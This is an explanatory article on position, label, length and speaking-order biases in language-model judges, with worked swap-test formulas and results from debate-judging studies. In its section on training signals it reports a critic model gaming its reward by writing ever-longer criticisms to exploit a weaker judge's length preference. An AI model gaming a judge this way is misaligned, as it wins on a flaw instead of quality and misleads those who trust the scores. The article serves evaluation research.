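# Positional, length and lexical biases of language-model judges, and whether they hold on other datasets

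## What a language-model judge does and which biases are in question

A language-model judge is a large language model that evaluates a piece of text, usually the output of another language model. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) describes the setup as a task, one or more responses to it, and a grading scheme, or rubric. A judge can work pointwise, scoring one response at a time, or pairwise, reading two responses and naming the better one. Position bias can occur only when a judge is given two responses in some order, so most of the research on it concerns pairwise comparison.

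Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) used a typical pairwise prompt in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. The judge sees a user's question, then the answer of "Assistant A", then that of "Assistant B". It must write a short explanation and finish with A, B, or C for a tie. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) lists prompts with two options (no ties), three (ties allowed) and four (separate ties for two good answers and two bad ones). Without a tie option, the judge must choose even when the answers are equally good, and an irrelevant feature of the prompt can then easily decide the verdict.

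People use language-model judges because they are cheap and often agree with humans. On MT-bench, a set of 80 two-part questions that Zheng and colleagues wrote, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of non-tied votes, while the experts agreed with one another on 81%. The judges therefore work reasonably well on average, despite the biases described below.

Gu and colleagues also give a notation that helps locate the distortions: E ← P(x ⊕ C). The model P produces the evaluation E from the material x combined with a context C, which is the instructions and template around it. Ideally, the verdict would depend only on the material and the criteria, but it can also depend on incidental features of the template, such as which text comes first.

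### From two answers to a debate

Judging a debate is still a choice between two candidates, but each candidate responds to what the other has said. The Pro side argues for a motion, such as "Cities should ban private cars", and the Con side argues against it over several rounds. The order of speeches also gives one side the opening and one side the close. For instance, in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had two models argue over who committed the crime in a detective story. Each side gave three speeches (a reconstruction of the scene, an argument and a rebuttal), and side A always went first, so side B had the last word.

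Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, avoided this asymmetry by having both debaters write each round simultaneously, unlike in most debates between people. They did this because earlier work suggested that a debater who can read the opponent's speech from the same round gains an advantage with the judge.

The prompt below follows, in shortened and altered form, the kind of template that Liu, Liu and He (2024), in *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation*, gave to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4:

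> The motion is "Cities should ban private cars". A speaks for it, B against it.
>
> [Opening speech by A, 150 words. Reply by B, 220 words. Second speech by A, 140 words. Closing speech by B, 230 words.]
>
> Who won, A or B? Reply with one letter.

Four things in this prompt can sway the verdict without being reasons for it.

- **Slot** is the place, first or second, that a candidate takes where the prompt shows or lists the candidates. The last line lists A first and B second. Position bias is a tendency to choose a candidate because of its slot.
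- **Label** is the word or symbol that stands for a candidate, here the letters A and B. Lexical bias is a tendency to choose a candidate because of its label. A judge might produce "B" more readily than "A" whoever B happens to be.
- **Speaking order** belongs to the debate itself. B has the last word, and would still have it if the final question read "B or A?". A speaking-order effect is a tendency to favour the side that speaks first or last, whatever its slot.
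- **Length** favours B too, with 450 words to A's 290. Length bias is a tendency to prefer the longer (or the shorter) text beyond what its content warrants. The qualification matters, since the longer speech may simply contain more good arguments.

In a debate, the judge may also have a stance bias, which is a tendency to favour the Pro or the Con side of motions in general. Suppose the judge replies "B", and B is in the second slot, has the label "B", speaks last, speaks at greater length and argues Con. Any of these could explain the verdict, or B may have argued better. We cannot tell which from one verdict, or even from a thousand if every prompt has the same layout.

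Some of the features are much easier to vary than others. The template sets the slot and label, so a researcher can swap them without changing the wording of the debate. Speaking order and length are part of the debate itself. Giving A the last word, for example, requires a new debate, because a closing speech responds to the earlier speeches.

"Lexical bias" covers only label words, as in the work of Liu, Liu and He. A preference for certain wording or style inside the texts needs a different test, because exchanging the letters A and B leaves each speaker's wording unchanged. One such preference is what Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues call pro-jargon bias, the tendency to take technical or legalistic language for expertise. They rewrote one side's speeches to exploit this and three other weaknesses, and asked 369 people to judge the debates. Across all four weaknesses, the verdicts moved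 8.6 percentage points toward the rewritten side, but the data were too thin to establish an effect of jargon by itself.

### What judges are for, and what a biased verdict costs

Language-model judges are most often used for benchmarking. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) call them the dominant way of evaluating language models. Developers have a judge compare two systems' answers to a set of questions and report the share of wins. If the judge's verdict depends on the order in which the answers appear, so does the ranking. In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT compare its own answers to 80 questions with those of Vicuna-13B, a small open model. Vicuna won on 66 questions when its answers came second and on two when the same answers came first.

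Judges also supply training signals. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model produces answers, a judge scores them, and training reinforces whatever scored well. A bias does more damage here than in a benchmark, because training pushes the model to exploit it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions, with a weaker model as judge. In preliminary runs without a word limit on the criticism, the criticisms grew much longer and the critic soon won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for length. A limit of up to 150 words stopped this. The researchers consider the limit an imperfect remedy, since it can also keep a critic from making a good point properly.

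The third use is supervision. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 that two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a human or a weaker model, hoping that the truth would be easier to defend than a falsehood. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with debaters who had read a story the judges had not. Model judges answered 76% of the questions correctly after a debate and 48% without one. Carro and colleagues later found that debate made human judges more accurate but brought weaker models no comparable gain in most settings.

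In this use, a biased judge may favor the debater who speaks last or longest over the one who is right. Bias also makes the research results hard to interpret. Khan and colleagues had a method for revising arguments that raised the debaters' win rate but also made the arguments much longer, and at first they could not tell whether the revisions themselves or the added length had produced the wins. They eventually set strict word limits and judged every debate twice, swapping the debaters' order the second time.

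### Two findings from 2023

The history of position bias in model judges begins, for practical purposes, with two papers that appeared within weeks of each other.

To make the test deliberately hard, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer the first part of each MT-bench question twice. This gave 80 pairs of very similar answers, some hard even for people to tell apart. Three judges then compared each pair in both orders. A judge without position bias should pick the same answer both times or declare a tie both times. The researchers ran the test with their default prompt and again with three worked examples of good judging added.

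| Judge | Prompt | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured first slot | Favoured second slot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | default | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude-v1 | with examples | 63.7% | 21.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | default | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | with examples | 55.0% | 16.2% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4 | default | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-4 | with examples | 77.5% | 10.0% | 12.5% |

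(The small remainders are mostly replies in the wrong format.)

With the default prompt, all three judges tended to favour the first slot. When the researchers renamed the assistants, Claude-v1's first-slot share fell from 75.0% to 11.2%, so a good part of its apparent position bias was a preference for the name "Assistant A". The bias also varied by subject. On humanities questions, 60% of verdicts favoured the first slot and 4% the second, while on mathematics questions the figures were 4% and 10%.

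Wang and colleagues used a different set of 80 questions and compared answers from different models rather than two answers from the same one. GPT-4 again favored the answer shown first. Vicuna-13B beat ChatGPT on 51.3% of the questions when its answer came first and on 23.8% when it came second. ChatGPT as judge strongly favored the second answer, giving Vicuna 66 wins when its answer came second and two when it came first. The size of the bias also depended on the opponent. When GPT-4 compared Vicuna with the weaker Alpaca-13B, Vicuna won 92.5% of the time in either position, presumably because the difference in quality was too large for the order to matter.

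The two papers agree about GPT-4 but contradict each other about GPT-3.5, which Wang and colleagues call ChatGPT. The judges showed a positional bias even though both prompts told them to ignore the order of the answers. Wang and colleagues asked for two scores and Zheng and colleagues for a letter, but this difference doesn't seem to explain the contradiction, because GPT-3.5 still favoured the first slot, by 33.8% to 11.2%, when Zheng and colleagues tried a scoring prompt on their own questions. The remaining possible causes are the questions, the quality of the answers and the rest of the prompts' wording, and the two papers don't show which is responsible. A year later, Liu, Liu and He found that both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to favour the second slot when judging debates.

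Even so, the first result became a general rule. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), which used GPT-5.1 as its judge, cites Zheng and colleagues as showing that model judges tend to prefer the answer shown first. That earlier study had tested Claude-v1, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on one set of questions. The citation does little harm here because the 2026 paper ran every comparison in both orders and counted contradictory verdicts as ties, which works whichever answer the judge favors. Correcting specifically for a first-answer preference could easily make the results worse if the judge didn't have one. Models have also changed since 2023, and Norman and colleagues report that position bias is generally lower in frontier models but not gone. How well a bias measured on one dataset predicts bias on another is therefore an open question, and answering it takes more than one kind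 of check.

### Robustness check, held-out data, replication

Take the claim that GPT-3.5 leans to the first slot, as measured on the 80 MT-bench pairs.

A robustness check repeats a test on the same data with one part of the procedure changed, such as the prompt or the labels. In the table above, adding worked examples to the prompt moved GPT-3.5's bias from the first slot to the second on the same questions. Another check used the scoring prompt, and the bias stayed in the same direction. Together, these results suggest that the bias comes from the combination of GPT-3.5 and the prompt, not from GPT-3.5 alone, but neither check shows whether it holds on other questions.

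If a team tries twenty prompts on 50 of the pairs and keeps the one that shows the least bias, some of that prompt's success will be luck, because the best of twenty noisy results nearly always looks better than it is. The other 30 pairs can expose this if they are held-out data, meaning that nobody looks at them until the hypothesis, prompt or correction is fixed. A good result on them means that the prompt works on MT-bench questions in general, not just on the 50 used to choose it. But all 80 pairs come from the same source, with the same eight categories of question and the same model writing the answers.

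A replication repeats the test on new questions and answers, with the same judge and prompt, and compares the direction and size of the bias, and the uncertainty around both, with the original result. Checking only whether the bias is statistically significant again is not enough, because a bias of 3 points and a bias of 49 can both be significant but would call for very different precautions.

By this standard, Wang and colleagues did not replicate Zheng and colleagues' study, and did not set out to. Their questions, candidate answers and prompt all differed from those in the earlier study, so their opposite result for GPT-3.5 shows that the bias can reverse, but not what causes the reversal.

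## Measuring position bias with swapped pairs

Both 2023 studies tested for position bias by showing the judge each pair of candidates in both orders, which is still the standard test. In *MEDit-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for video editing, a model judge preferred human-edited videos to AI-edited ones 55.6% of the time when the human edit came first and 20.2% when it came second, so the winner in a test with only one order would have depended on which order was used.

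The procedure is short. Call the candidates X and Y.

1. Ask the judge to compare them with X in the first slot and Y in the second.
2. Ask again in a separate call, with Y first and X second and every other word of the prompt unchanged.
3. Translate both verdicts from slots into candidates.
4. Sort the pair by how the two translated verdicts compare, and repeat for every pair in the sample.

The translation is easy to get wrong. A judge that replies "A" both times has contradicted itself, because "A" meant X in the first call and Y in the second, even though the raw log looks consistent. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) defines the translation as two small functions, one for each order. With X first, A becomes X and B becomes Y, and with Y first the mapping is reversed. A tie stays a tie in both orders.

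Every pair then falls into one of five groups. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same groups under other names. The table gives invented counts for two judges that each compared 100 pairs.

| Outcome | Symbol | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same candidate both times | C | 60 | 60 |
| First slot both times | F | 15 | 30 |
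| Second slot both times | S | 15 | 0 |
| Tie both times | T | 6 | 6 |
| Tie once | U | 4 | 4 |
| **Flip rate** | | 30% | 30% |
| **Verdicts for the first slot** | | 50% | 65% |
| **Net bias** | | 0 | 0.15 |

The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the winner changes with the order, (F + S) / N, where N is the number of pairs. It is 30% for both judges. The first-versus-second split shows which position the flips favor. It is 15 to 15 for judge 1 and 30 to 0 for judge 2.

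P(first) is the share of all verdicts that go to the first slot, with a tie counting as half a verdict for each. A consistent choice always adds one verdict to each slot, because the winner stands first in one call and second in the other. A judge that ignores order therefore ends up at exactly 50%, however much better one candidate is. Only the flips can move the figure, along with the single ties if they lean one way (in the table they split evenly). This gives

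> P(first) − 0.5 = (F − S) / 2N

The net bias is |P(first) − 0.5|. Judge 1 has a net bias of zero, although swapping the order changes its choice of winner as often as it changes judge 2's.

This can happen because Judge 1's verdicts vary at random on close pairs, or because it favors different slots on different pairs and these preferences cancel out. Zheng and colleagues found an example of the second, with opposite slot preferences on humanities and mathematics questions. Such cancelling does little harm if a benchmark reports only an overall win rate and each candidate comes first equally often. But the individual verdicts are still biased, which is a problem for anyone who uses them, for instance as training data.

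A judge can give the same verdict in both orders and still be wrong. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested four judges on JudgeBench, a benchmark with a reference verdict for every pair. On pairs where the verdict did not flip, the judges matched the reference only 60–69% of the time. On pairs where it did flip, the verdict from a single order matched 47–51% of the time. A figure near 50% is almost guaranteed for these pairs, because a judge that picks each candidate once must be right in one of the two orders.

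Papers differ in how they count a tie in only one of the two calls, and this can change the reported rate a great deal. Zarei and colleagues report both the strict flip rate and a "total order disagreement" of (F + S + U) / N. In one of their settings with a tie option, GPT-5-mini had a strict flip rate of 12.8% and a total disagreement of 39.2%. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) counts any two verdicts that are not exact opposites as inconsistent, which would include single ties. On 1,120 pairs, it found 25.3% inconsistency for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen-3-4B and 76.2% for Llama3-8B. These three figures are comparable with one another, but not with a strict flip rate from another paper.

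Counting flips also ignores how far the judgment moved. If swapping the order changes a response's chance of winning from 51% to 49%, that counts as a flip, but a much larger change from 95% to 55% does not. For judges with graded outputs, *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) measures the distance between the judgments from the two orders, using both mean absolute error and mean squared error. Squared error gives large shifts more weight. Having the judge answer without written reasoning always reduced the squared error, even where it increased the absolute error, so it mainly reduced large shifts.

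### Why it takes two orders

Zhang and colleagues set out the logic in log-odds. If a judge picks X with probability P(X) and Y with probability P(Y), the log-odds are the natural logarithm of P(X)/P(Y). They are zero when both verdicts are equally likely and positive when the judge favours X. In the model, they consist of a preference for the candidate, θ, and a slot effect, β, which changes sign when the candidates trade places:

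> X first: log-odds = 2θ + 2β
>
> Y first: log-odds = 2θ − 2β

(The 2 appears because the model adds θ and β to X's score and subtracts them from Y's.) A positive β favours the first slot.

Suppose a judge picks X 80% of the time when X comes first. The log-odds are ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39, so θ + β ≈ 0.69. The judge may strongly prefer X and have no slot effect (θ = 0.69, β = 0), or it may be indifferent between the candidates and favour the first slot (θ = 0, β = 0.69). Raising θ and lowering β by the same amount leaves every prediction for this order unchanged, so collecting more verdicts in this order cannot separate θ from β.

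Now put Y first, and suppose the judge picks X 40% of the time. The log-odds are ln(0.4/0.6) ≈ −0.41. Adding the two equations removes β, and subtracting one from the other removes θ:

> θ = (1.39 − 0.41) / 4 ≈ 0.25
>
> β = (1.39 + 0.41) / 4 ≈ 0.45

The judge mildly prefers X, but its slot effect is nearly twice as strong. Allowing ties doesn't change the calculation, because in this model the tie term cancels out of the ratio P(X)/P(Y).

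In practice a judge returns a verdict rather than a probability, so estimating its bias takes many swapped pairs. Zhang and colleagues simulated this with 1,000 comparisons and two artificial judges. Their estimate of β settled at 0.01 for the unbiased judge and at 1.40 for the biased one, whose true value they had set at 2.0. The method got the direction of the bias right but underestimated its size by 30%, possibly because it approximates the exact calculation. When they used verdicts from only one order, the estimate stayed far from the true value.

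The model also gives each judge a single β. If the bias varies by subject, the estimate is an average over the questions in the sample. Besides position bias, β includes any preference for the letter "A", because the first slot keeps that label when the candidates are swapped.

*LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in model responses, reports both a swap error and a fitted order term of this general kind for eight judges. The swap error measures whether verdicts change, and the order term measures which way they lean. GPT-5.4 was the only judge whose confidence interval for the order term included zero in both conditions. Most of the others leaned toward "Version B", and Llama-4-Maverick leaned toward "Version A".

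### Slot effect or random instability

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so a judge may reverse its verdict between two calls even when the prompt is unchanged. Some flips are therefore noise. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) calculate how common these flips can be. If a judge consistently prefers one candidate and picks it with probability p on every call, whatever the order, its two verdicts disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which never exceeds 50%. If a judge instead ignores the content and picks the first slot with probability q, it names different candidates whenever it picks the same slot in both orders. This happens with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is never below 50%.

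Judges from four families of open models each compared 1,164 pairs in both orders. Gemma 2 reversed its verdict on 78.8% of them, Yi 1.5 on 53.4%, Llama 3.1 on 47.3% and Qwen 2.5 on 42.1%. Independent noise would reverse at most about half the verdicts, so it cannot explain Gemma's rate. A judge that only followed slots would reach that rate by picking its preferred slot about 88% of the time (q ≈ 0.88). Yi's rate is too close to 50% for much confidence, since even a few ties in only one of the two orders could push a judge above that level. Below 50%, the reversal rate alone cannot distinguish noise from a weaker slot effect.

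Repeating identical calls gives a sharper comparison. If order had no effect, swapping the order should change the verdict about as often as repeating the same call does. Zarei and colleagues provide data for this check. They had four judges compare summaries of 50 news articles in three identical passes, with 300 swapped pairs in each pass. The figures below are for prompts that required a winner.

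| Judge | Verdicts that changed between identical calls | Pairs that flipped with the order |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.6% | 45.3–46.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 4.1% | 31.0–32.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.8% | 42.3–46.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 14.9% | 20.7–26.0% |

GPT-4o-mini almost never changed its verdict when the order stayed the same, so nearly all its flips come from the order. For GPT-OSS-120b, noise alone would produce flips on about 15% of pairs, so position accounts for only 6 to 11 percentage points of its flip rate.

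A judge may give the same verdict every time it sees the same prompt and still be biased. One that always picked the response shown first would be consistent across repeated calls, but would change its preferred response whenever the order was swapped. Norman and colleagues found a milder case in Qwen 3 8B, which had a test-retest reliability of 0.992 and a net bias of 0.192.

For the same reason, a majority vote over repeated calls doesn't help if the order stays fixed, because every vote contains the same slot effect. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its main comparisons, which always put the reference answer first. *MEDit-Bench* averaged both orders for its published win rates, but compared the judge with human viewers using the majority of three calls that all showed the human edit first. The judge and the viewers agreed 59.9% of the time, compared with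 50% by chance, and the slot effect may explain some of the disagreement.

### Which pairs, which options, how many calls

A researcher can run the test on real pairs or on two copies of the same answer. With identical answers, θ is zero by construction, so if the judge has to name a winner, any overall preference comes from the slot or its label, and a single order is enough to detect it. If ties are allowed, though, a judge can pass trivially by declaring one. Zheng and colleagues found that their judges always declared a tie between identical answers but often contradicted themselves on similar ones. Real pairs are also needed to measure how many verdicts the bias would change in use, where it competes with real differences in quality.

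Zarei and colleagues tested whether the similarity of two texts predicts which pairs are vulnerable to position bias, scoring similarity with embeddings (numerical representations of meaning). Flipped pairs averaged 0.876 and consistent pairs 0.868, a negligible difference. But all their pairs were summaries of the same article at about the same length, so there was little variation to detect.

The next choice is whether to allow ties. A forced choice gives every pair a winner and keeps the formulas simple, but it conceals indifference, as Zhang and colleagues prove. If a judge splits its forced verdicts 60–40 between X and Y, it may favor one answer in every pair, or it may be indifferent in half the pairs and split the rest 30–20, and the forced verdicts would look the same. A tie option reveals indifference, although judges differ greatly in how readily they use it, and offering it can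 shift the other verdicts. It also makes a low flip rate easier to achieve, since a judge that always answered "tie" would never flip but would be useless. Zarei and colleagues therefore report the share of consistent winners, C / N, alongside the disagreement rate.

Judging each pair in the second order takes priority over repeating calls, because the slot effect cannot be detected from one order alone. After that, extra calls are usually more useful on new pairs, since repeated calls reduce only the noise in the verdict on a single pair. A reasonable compromise is to judge the whole dataset once in each order and repeat a small subset to estimate the noise level, as Zarei and colleagues did by repeating 50 of their 200 articles.

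### Fifteen judges on two benchmarks

In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) applied the swap procedure to 15 judges from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families, in over 150,000 evaluations. On MT-Bench, the judges compared answers from 30 models with those of Vicuna-13B and had to name a winner. On DevBench, a benchmark of software-development tasks, they compared the work of 10 models with a human's and could declare a tie. Each judge evaluated 2,400 swapped pairs on MT-Bench and 1,120 on DevBench. Shi and colleagues also ran a subset of the prompts three times each.

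Their "preference fairness" score gives the direction of the bias, from −1 (always the first slot) to 1 (always the second). The published formula reduces to (S − F) / N, which is twice the net bias, with a sign to show direction. If the judge declares a tie in only one of the two calls, that counts as a flip toward the slot it chose in the other. The table below covers six of the judges, and each cell gives the MT-Bench result followed by the DevBench result.

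| Judge | Repetition stability | Consistent across orders | Preference fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.97 / 0.97 | 0.82 / 0.83 | 0.02 / −0.13 |
| GPT-4o | 1.00 / 0.98 | 0.76 / 0.80 | −0.12 / −0.12 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.96 / 0.99 | 0.70 / 0.76 | 0.06 / −0.02 |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 0.96 / 0.95 | 0.82 / 0.76 | 0.01 / 0.22 |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.57 / 0.23 | 0.18 / 0.75 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.96 / 0.99 | 0.80 / 0.89 | −0.05 / −0.03 |

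Both of the invented judges have real counterparts. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 flipped on 18% of pairs, with almost no overall preference for either slot. On DevBench, Claude-3-Haiku was inconsistent on 77% of pairs and nearly always favoured the second slot in those cases. GPT-4 favoured the first slot on DevBench, but we can't tell from the study why its preference changed, because the benchmarks differ in their tasks, in the opponent and in whether the judge could declare a tie.

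Shi and colleagues conclude that the position bias of capable judges is not due to chance. Their data support this, though noise matters more than the stability scores suggest. The score is the average share of the most frequent verdict in three trials, so with two options a score of 0.97 means two identical calls disagreed about 6% of the time. GPT-4's flip rate on MT-Bench was three times that.

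Shi and colleagues also looked for what predicts position bias, using stepwise regression, which adds and removes variables according to how much they improve the fit. The lengths of the question, the answers and the whole prompt did not help predict consistency, and answer length helped only slightly to predict which position a judge favored. Judges could still prefer longer answers, since these results concern only the effect of length on position bias. The quality gap between the candidates mattered far more than length. The gap was the distance of the win rate from 50%, with a consistent win counted as one and a tie or flip as half. Judges were least consistent when the win rate was near 50% and became more consistent toward either extreme. This pattern held for each judge and on both benchmarks.

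Some of that pattern is an artefact of the measure. Since a flip counts as half a win for each side, frequent flips pull the win rate toward 50% whatever the real quality of the answers. If 40% of pairs flip, the win rate must be between 20% and 80%. Human ratings of the answers would have provided an independent measure of the quality gap. The analysis was also post hoc. The researchers looked for explanations after collecting the verdicts and did not vary quality or length themselves.

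Still, the log-odds model would predict this finding. The more likely winner changes with the order only when the slot effect β is larger than the preference θ, so verdicts should flip less often when the quality gap is wide. A flip rate therefore depends on the pairs as well as the judge, and a test on easy pairs can understate position bias. *Pinned and Still Unstable* ran its swap check only on answers from two models of clearly different strength, and it acknowledges that a small position effect could remain among the near-ties, where its judges' verdicts were least stable.

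## Separating label, slot and speaking order in a debate

The swap test counts any preference for the letter A as part of the slot effect, and it can't show whether a judge favours the last speaker in a debate.

Liu, Liu and He addressed both problems in their 2024 study of debate judging, which tested gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 and gpt-4-1106-preview. Newer models have long since replaced both, so the study's figures are not a guide to current judges. Its comparisons are still worth examining closely because some separate label, slot and speaking order much better than others.

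### The debates and the prompt

The debates come from debate.org, a website where users argued over motions in written rounds and other users voted on the result. Liu, Liu and He started with 77,655 debates and kept those with three to five rounds and no forfeits. The winner was the side that more voters found convincing, by a margin of more than two votes. Debates drew seven to ten votes on average, so the answer treated as correct is the opinion of a small, self-selected audience.

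Con closes about 78% of these debates and wins 55–63% of them, depending on the number of rounds. Always naming the closing side as the winner is right 67.5% of the time, so a judge that simply favoured the last speaker would look fairly competent. To prevent this, the researchers drew a balanced set of 1,300 debates, with equal numbers for each combination of winning side and closing side, so that Pro wins half of the debates and the closing side also wins half. Each combination has 125 debates of three rounds, 125 of four and 75 of five.

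As in the first section's example, the prompt gives the labelled speeches, then an instruction to name the winner by label. Here, a slot is a place in that instruction. The speeches always stay in their original order, so changing the slots moves a few characters, whereas in an ordinary pairwise test it moves whole answers.

The researchers used four sets of labels with both models (A/B, P/C, 1/−1 and Pro/Con, with Pro's label given first) and a fifth, M/N, with GPT-3.5 only. Three comparisons cover the effects of label, slot and speaking order.

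| Comparison | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed against shuffled slots | Order of the labels in the instruction | The debate, its speaking order, each side's label |
| A/B against B/A | Which side has which label | The debate and its speaking order; slots are random in both runs |
| Pro closes against Con closes | Who has the last word, and the debate itself | Labels, slots (Pro first), share of debates won by each side |

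Both models judged the debates reasonably well. On 75 debates that two of the researchers also judged, GPT-3.5 agreed with the audience 79.7% of the time and GPT-4 84.0%, compared with 77.3% and 78.7% for the researchers.

### Shuffling the slots

In the fixed runs, the instruction always listed Pro's label first. In the shuffled runs, the label order was random for each debate. With A/B labels, GPT-3.5 gave Con 86 debates in the fixed run that it had given Pro in the shuffled run, while 25 went the other way. Con therefore gained from always being listed second. The shift was toward Con for both models and all four label sets.

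The net change is 61 debates out of 1,300, or 4.7 percentage points, but this understates the slot effect because random shuffling leaves the order unchanged in about half the debates, making their two prompts identical. Moving Con from first to second in every debate should have about twice the effect. The last column below gives the adjusted figures.

| Judge | Labels | Moved to Con when Con was always second | Moved to Pro | Estimated effect of a full swap |
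|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | A/B | 86 | 25 | 9 points |
| GPT-3.5 | P/C | 205 | 16 | 29 points |
| GPT-3.5 | 1/−1 | 124 | 38 | 13 points |
| GPT-3.5 | Pro/Con | 79 | 34 | 7 points |
| GPT-4 | A/B | 54 | 6 | 7 points |
| GPT-4 | P/C | 39 | 9 | 5 points |
| GPT-4 | 1/−1 | 45 | 15 | 5 points |
| GPT-4 | Pro/Con | 63 | 11 | 8 points |

This is the cleanest of the three comparisons, since the debates, speeches and labels are the same in both runs. But the size of GPT-3.5's slot effect depended on the labels. It was about four times as large with P/C as with Pro/Con, so it can't be summarized by a single number.

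### Exchanging the labels

To test for lexical bias, the researchers judged every debate twice, once with Pro labeled A and Con labeled B, and once with the letters swapped. They randomized the slots in both runs, so neither letter had a fixed position in the instruction.

GPT-3.5 changed its winner in 237 debates. In 178 of them it answered "B" both times, choosing Con when Con was B and Pro when Pro was B. In the other 59 it answered "A" both times.

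McNemar's test checks whether such a split could be chance. It ignores every debate in which the winner stayed the same, because those carry no information about the direction of the change. If the letters made no difference, the 237 changes should divide about evenly, with 118.5 on each side. The test statistic measures how far the actual split is from that:

> χ² = (178 − 59)² / (178 + 59) = 14,161 / 237 ≈ 59.75

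Chance alone produces a value above 10.8 less than once in a thousand times, so GPT-3.5 almost certainly preferred "B" on these debates. (The researchers' figures for GPT-4 use a slightly stricter version, which subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring. It changes no conclusion.)

Con won 178 − 59 = 119 more of the 1,300 debates when it had the letter B, which raised its share of wins by about 9 percentage points. This increase measures the size of the bias better than the statistic, which also grows with the number of debates. If the random slots differed between the two runs, they also caused some of the 237 changes, but those changes should split about equally between the two sides and leave the difference of 119 roughly the same.

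| Judge | Labels exchanged | Same label both times | Preferred label | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | A and B | 178 B, 59 A | B | 9 points |
| GPT-3.5 | P and C | 166 P, 99 C | P | 5 points |
| GPT-3.5 | 1 and −1 | 556 −1, 33 1 | −1 | 40 points |
| GPT-3.5 | Pro and Con | 298 Con, 147 Pro | Con | 12 points |
| GPT-4 | A and B | 36 B, 4 A | B | 2 points |
| GPT-4 | P and C | 134 C, 6 P | C | 10 points |
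| GPT-4 | 1 and −1 | 166 −1, 11 1 | −1 | 12 points |
| GPT-4 | Pro and Con | 581 Con, 6 Pro | Con | 44 points |

The most dramatic result in the table is also the hardest to interpret. When the researchers swap the labels "Pro" and "Con", the user labelled "Con" is obviously arguing for the motion. A judge that rates the case against the motion as stronger may still answer "Con", because the word normally refers to that side, and the scoring then counts the answer as a win for the side that argued for it. Liu, Liu and He acknowledge that the contradiction could confuse the models.

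Confusion alone doesn't explain the results, though. A judge that read the labels as stances should also have answered "Pro" twice in many of the debates it thought Pro had won, but GPT-4 did so only six times, so something else pulled it toward the word "Con". That pull may depend on the contradiction, which makes the 44 points weak evidence about prompts whose labels make sense.

P/C and 1/−1 have a milder form of the same problem, since P and C are the initials of the two sides and −1 is a natural code for "against". The P/C result for GPT-3.5 is also doubtful because the main text of the study reports it as insignificant, while the McNemar test in the appendix gives p < 0.001. Of the four label sets tested with both judges, only A/B has no connection to either stance. Its lexical bias is 9 points for GPT-3.5 and 2 for GPT-4, far below the largest figures in the table.

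Liu, Liu and He used the labels M and N to test why GPT-3.5 preferred B. M and N are neighbours in the alphabet, as A and B are, but people rarely use them to mark a first and a second option. GPT-3.5 showed little preference between them. Liu, Liu and He conclude that the bias comes from how people conventionally use the letters, which would fit an effect of the letters' ordinal meaning.

This is plausible, but one pair of letters and one model can't establish it. A and B are also the usual labels for exam answers, so GPT-3.5 may have seen them used that way far more often than M and N. Ordinal meaning also doesn't explain the direction of the bias very well, since A normally ranks above B.

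### The side that speaks last

To measure the speaking-order effect, the researchers kept Pro in the first slot and compared debates that Pro closed with debates that Con closed. The table gives the share of debates in which the judge named Con the winner. The audience had named Con the winner of half the debates in each group.

| Judge | Labels | Con wins when Pro closes | Con wins when Con closes | Gap |
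|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | A/B | 39.4% | 66.5% | 27 points |
| GPT-3.5 | P/C | 37.5% | 71.4% | 34 points |
| GPT-3.5 | 1/−1 | 63.2% | 89.1% | 26 points |
| GPT-3.5 | Pro/Con | 35.3% | 63.2% | 28 points |
| GPT-4 | A/B | 44.8% | 54.9% | 10 points |
| GPT-4 | P/C | 57.3% | 64.9% | 8 points |
| GPT-4 | 1/−1 | 55.9% | 63.3% | 7 points |
| GPT-4 | Pro/Con | 68.7% | 75.0% | 6 points |

(Two rows need caution. The published table labels GPT-4's last row "1/−1" for a second time, and Pro/Con is the only set missing. GPT-3.5's Pro/Con row includes 674 debates that Con closed, although the balanced set has only 650.)

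The labels shift the overall level a lot. With 1/−1, GPT-3.5 chose Con most of the time, regardless of which side closed. But the gap barely depends on the labels. It stays between 26 and 34 points for GPT-3.5 and between 6 and 10 for GPT-4. For GPT-3.5 with A/B labels, the gap is about three times as large as either the estimated slot effect or the lexical bias.

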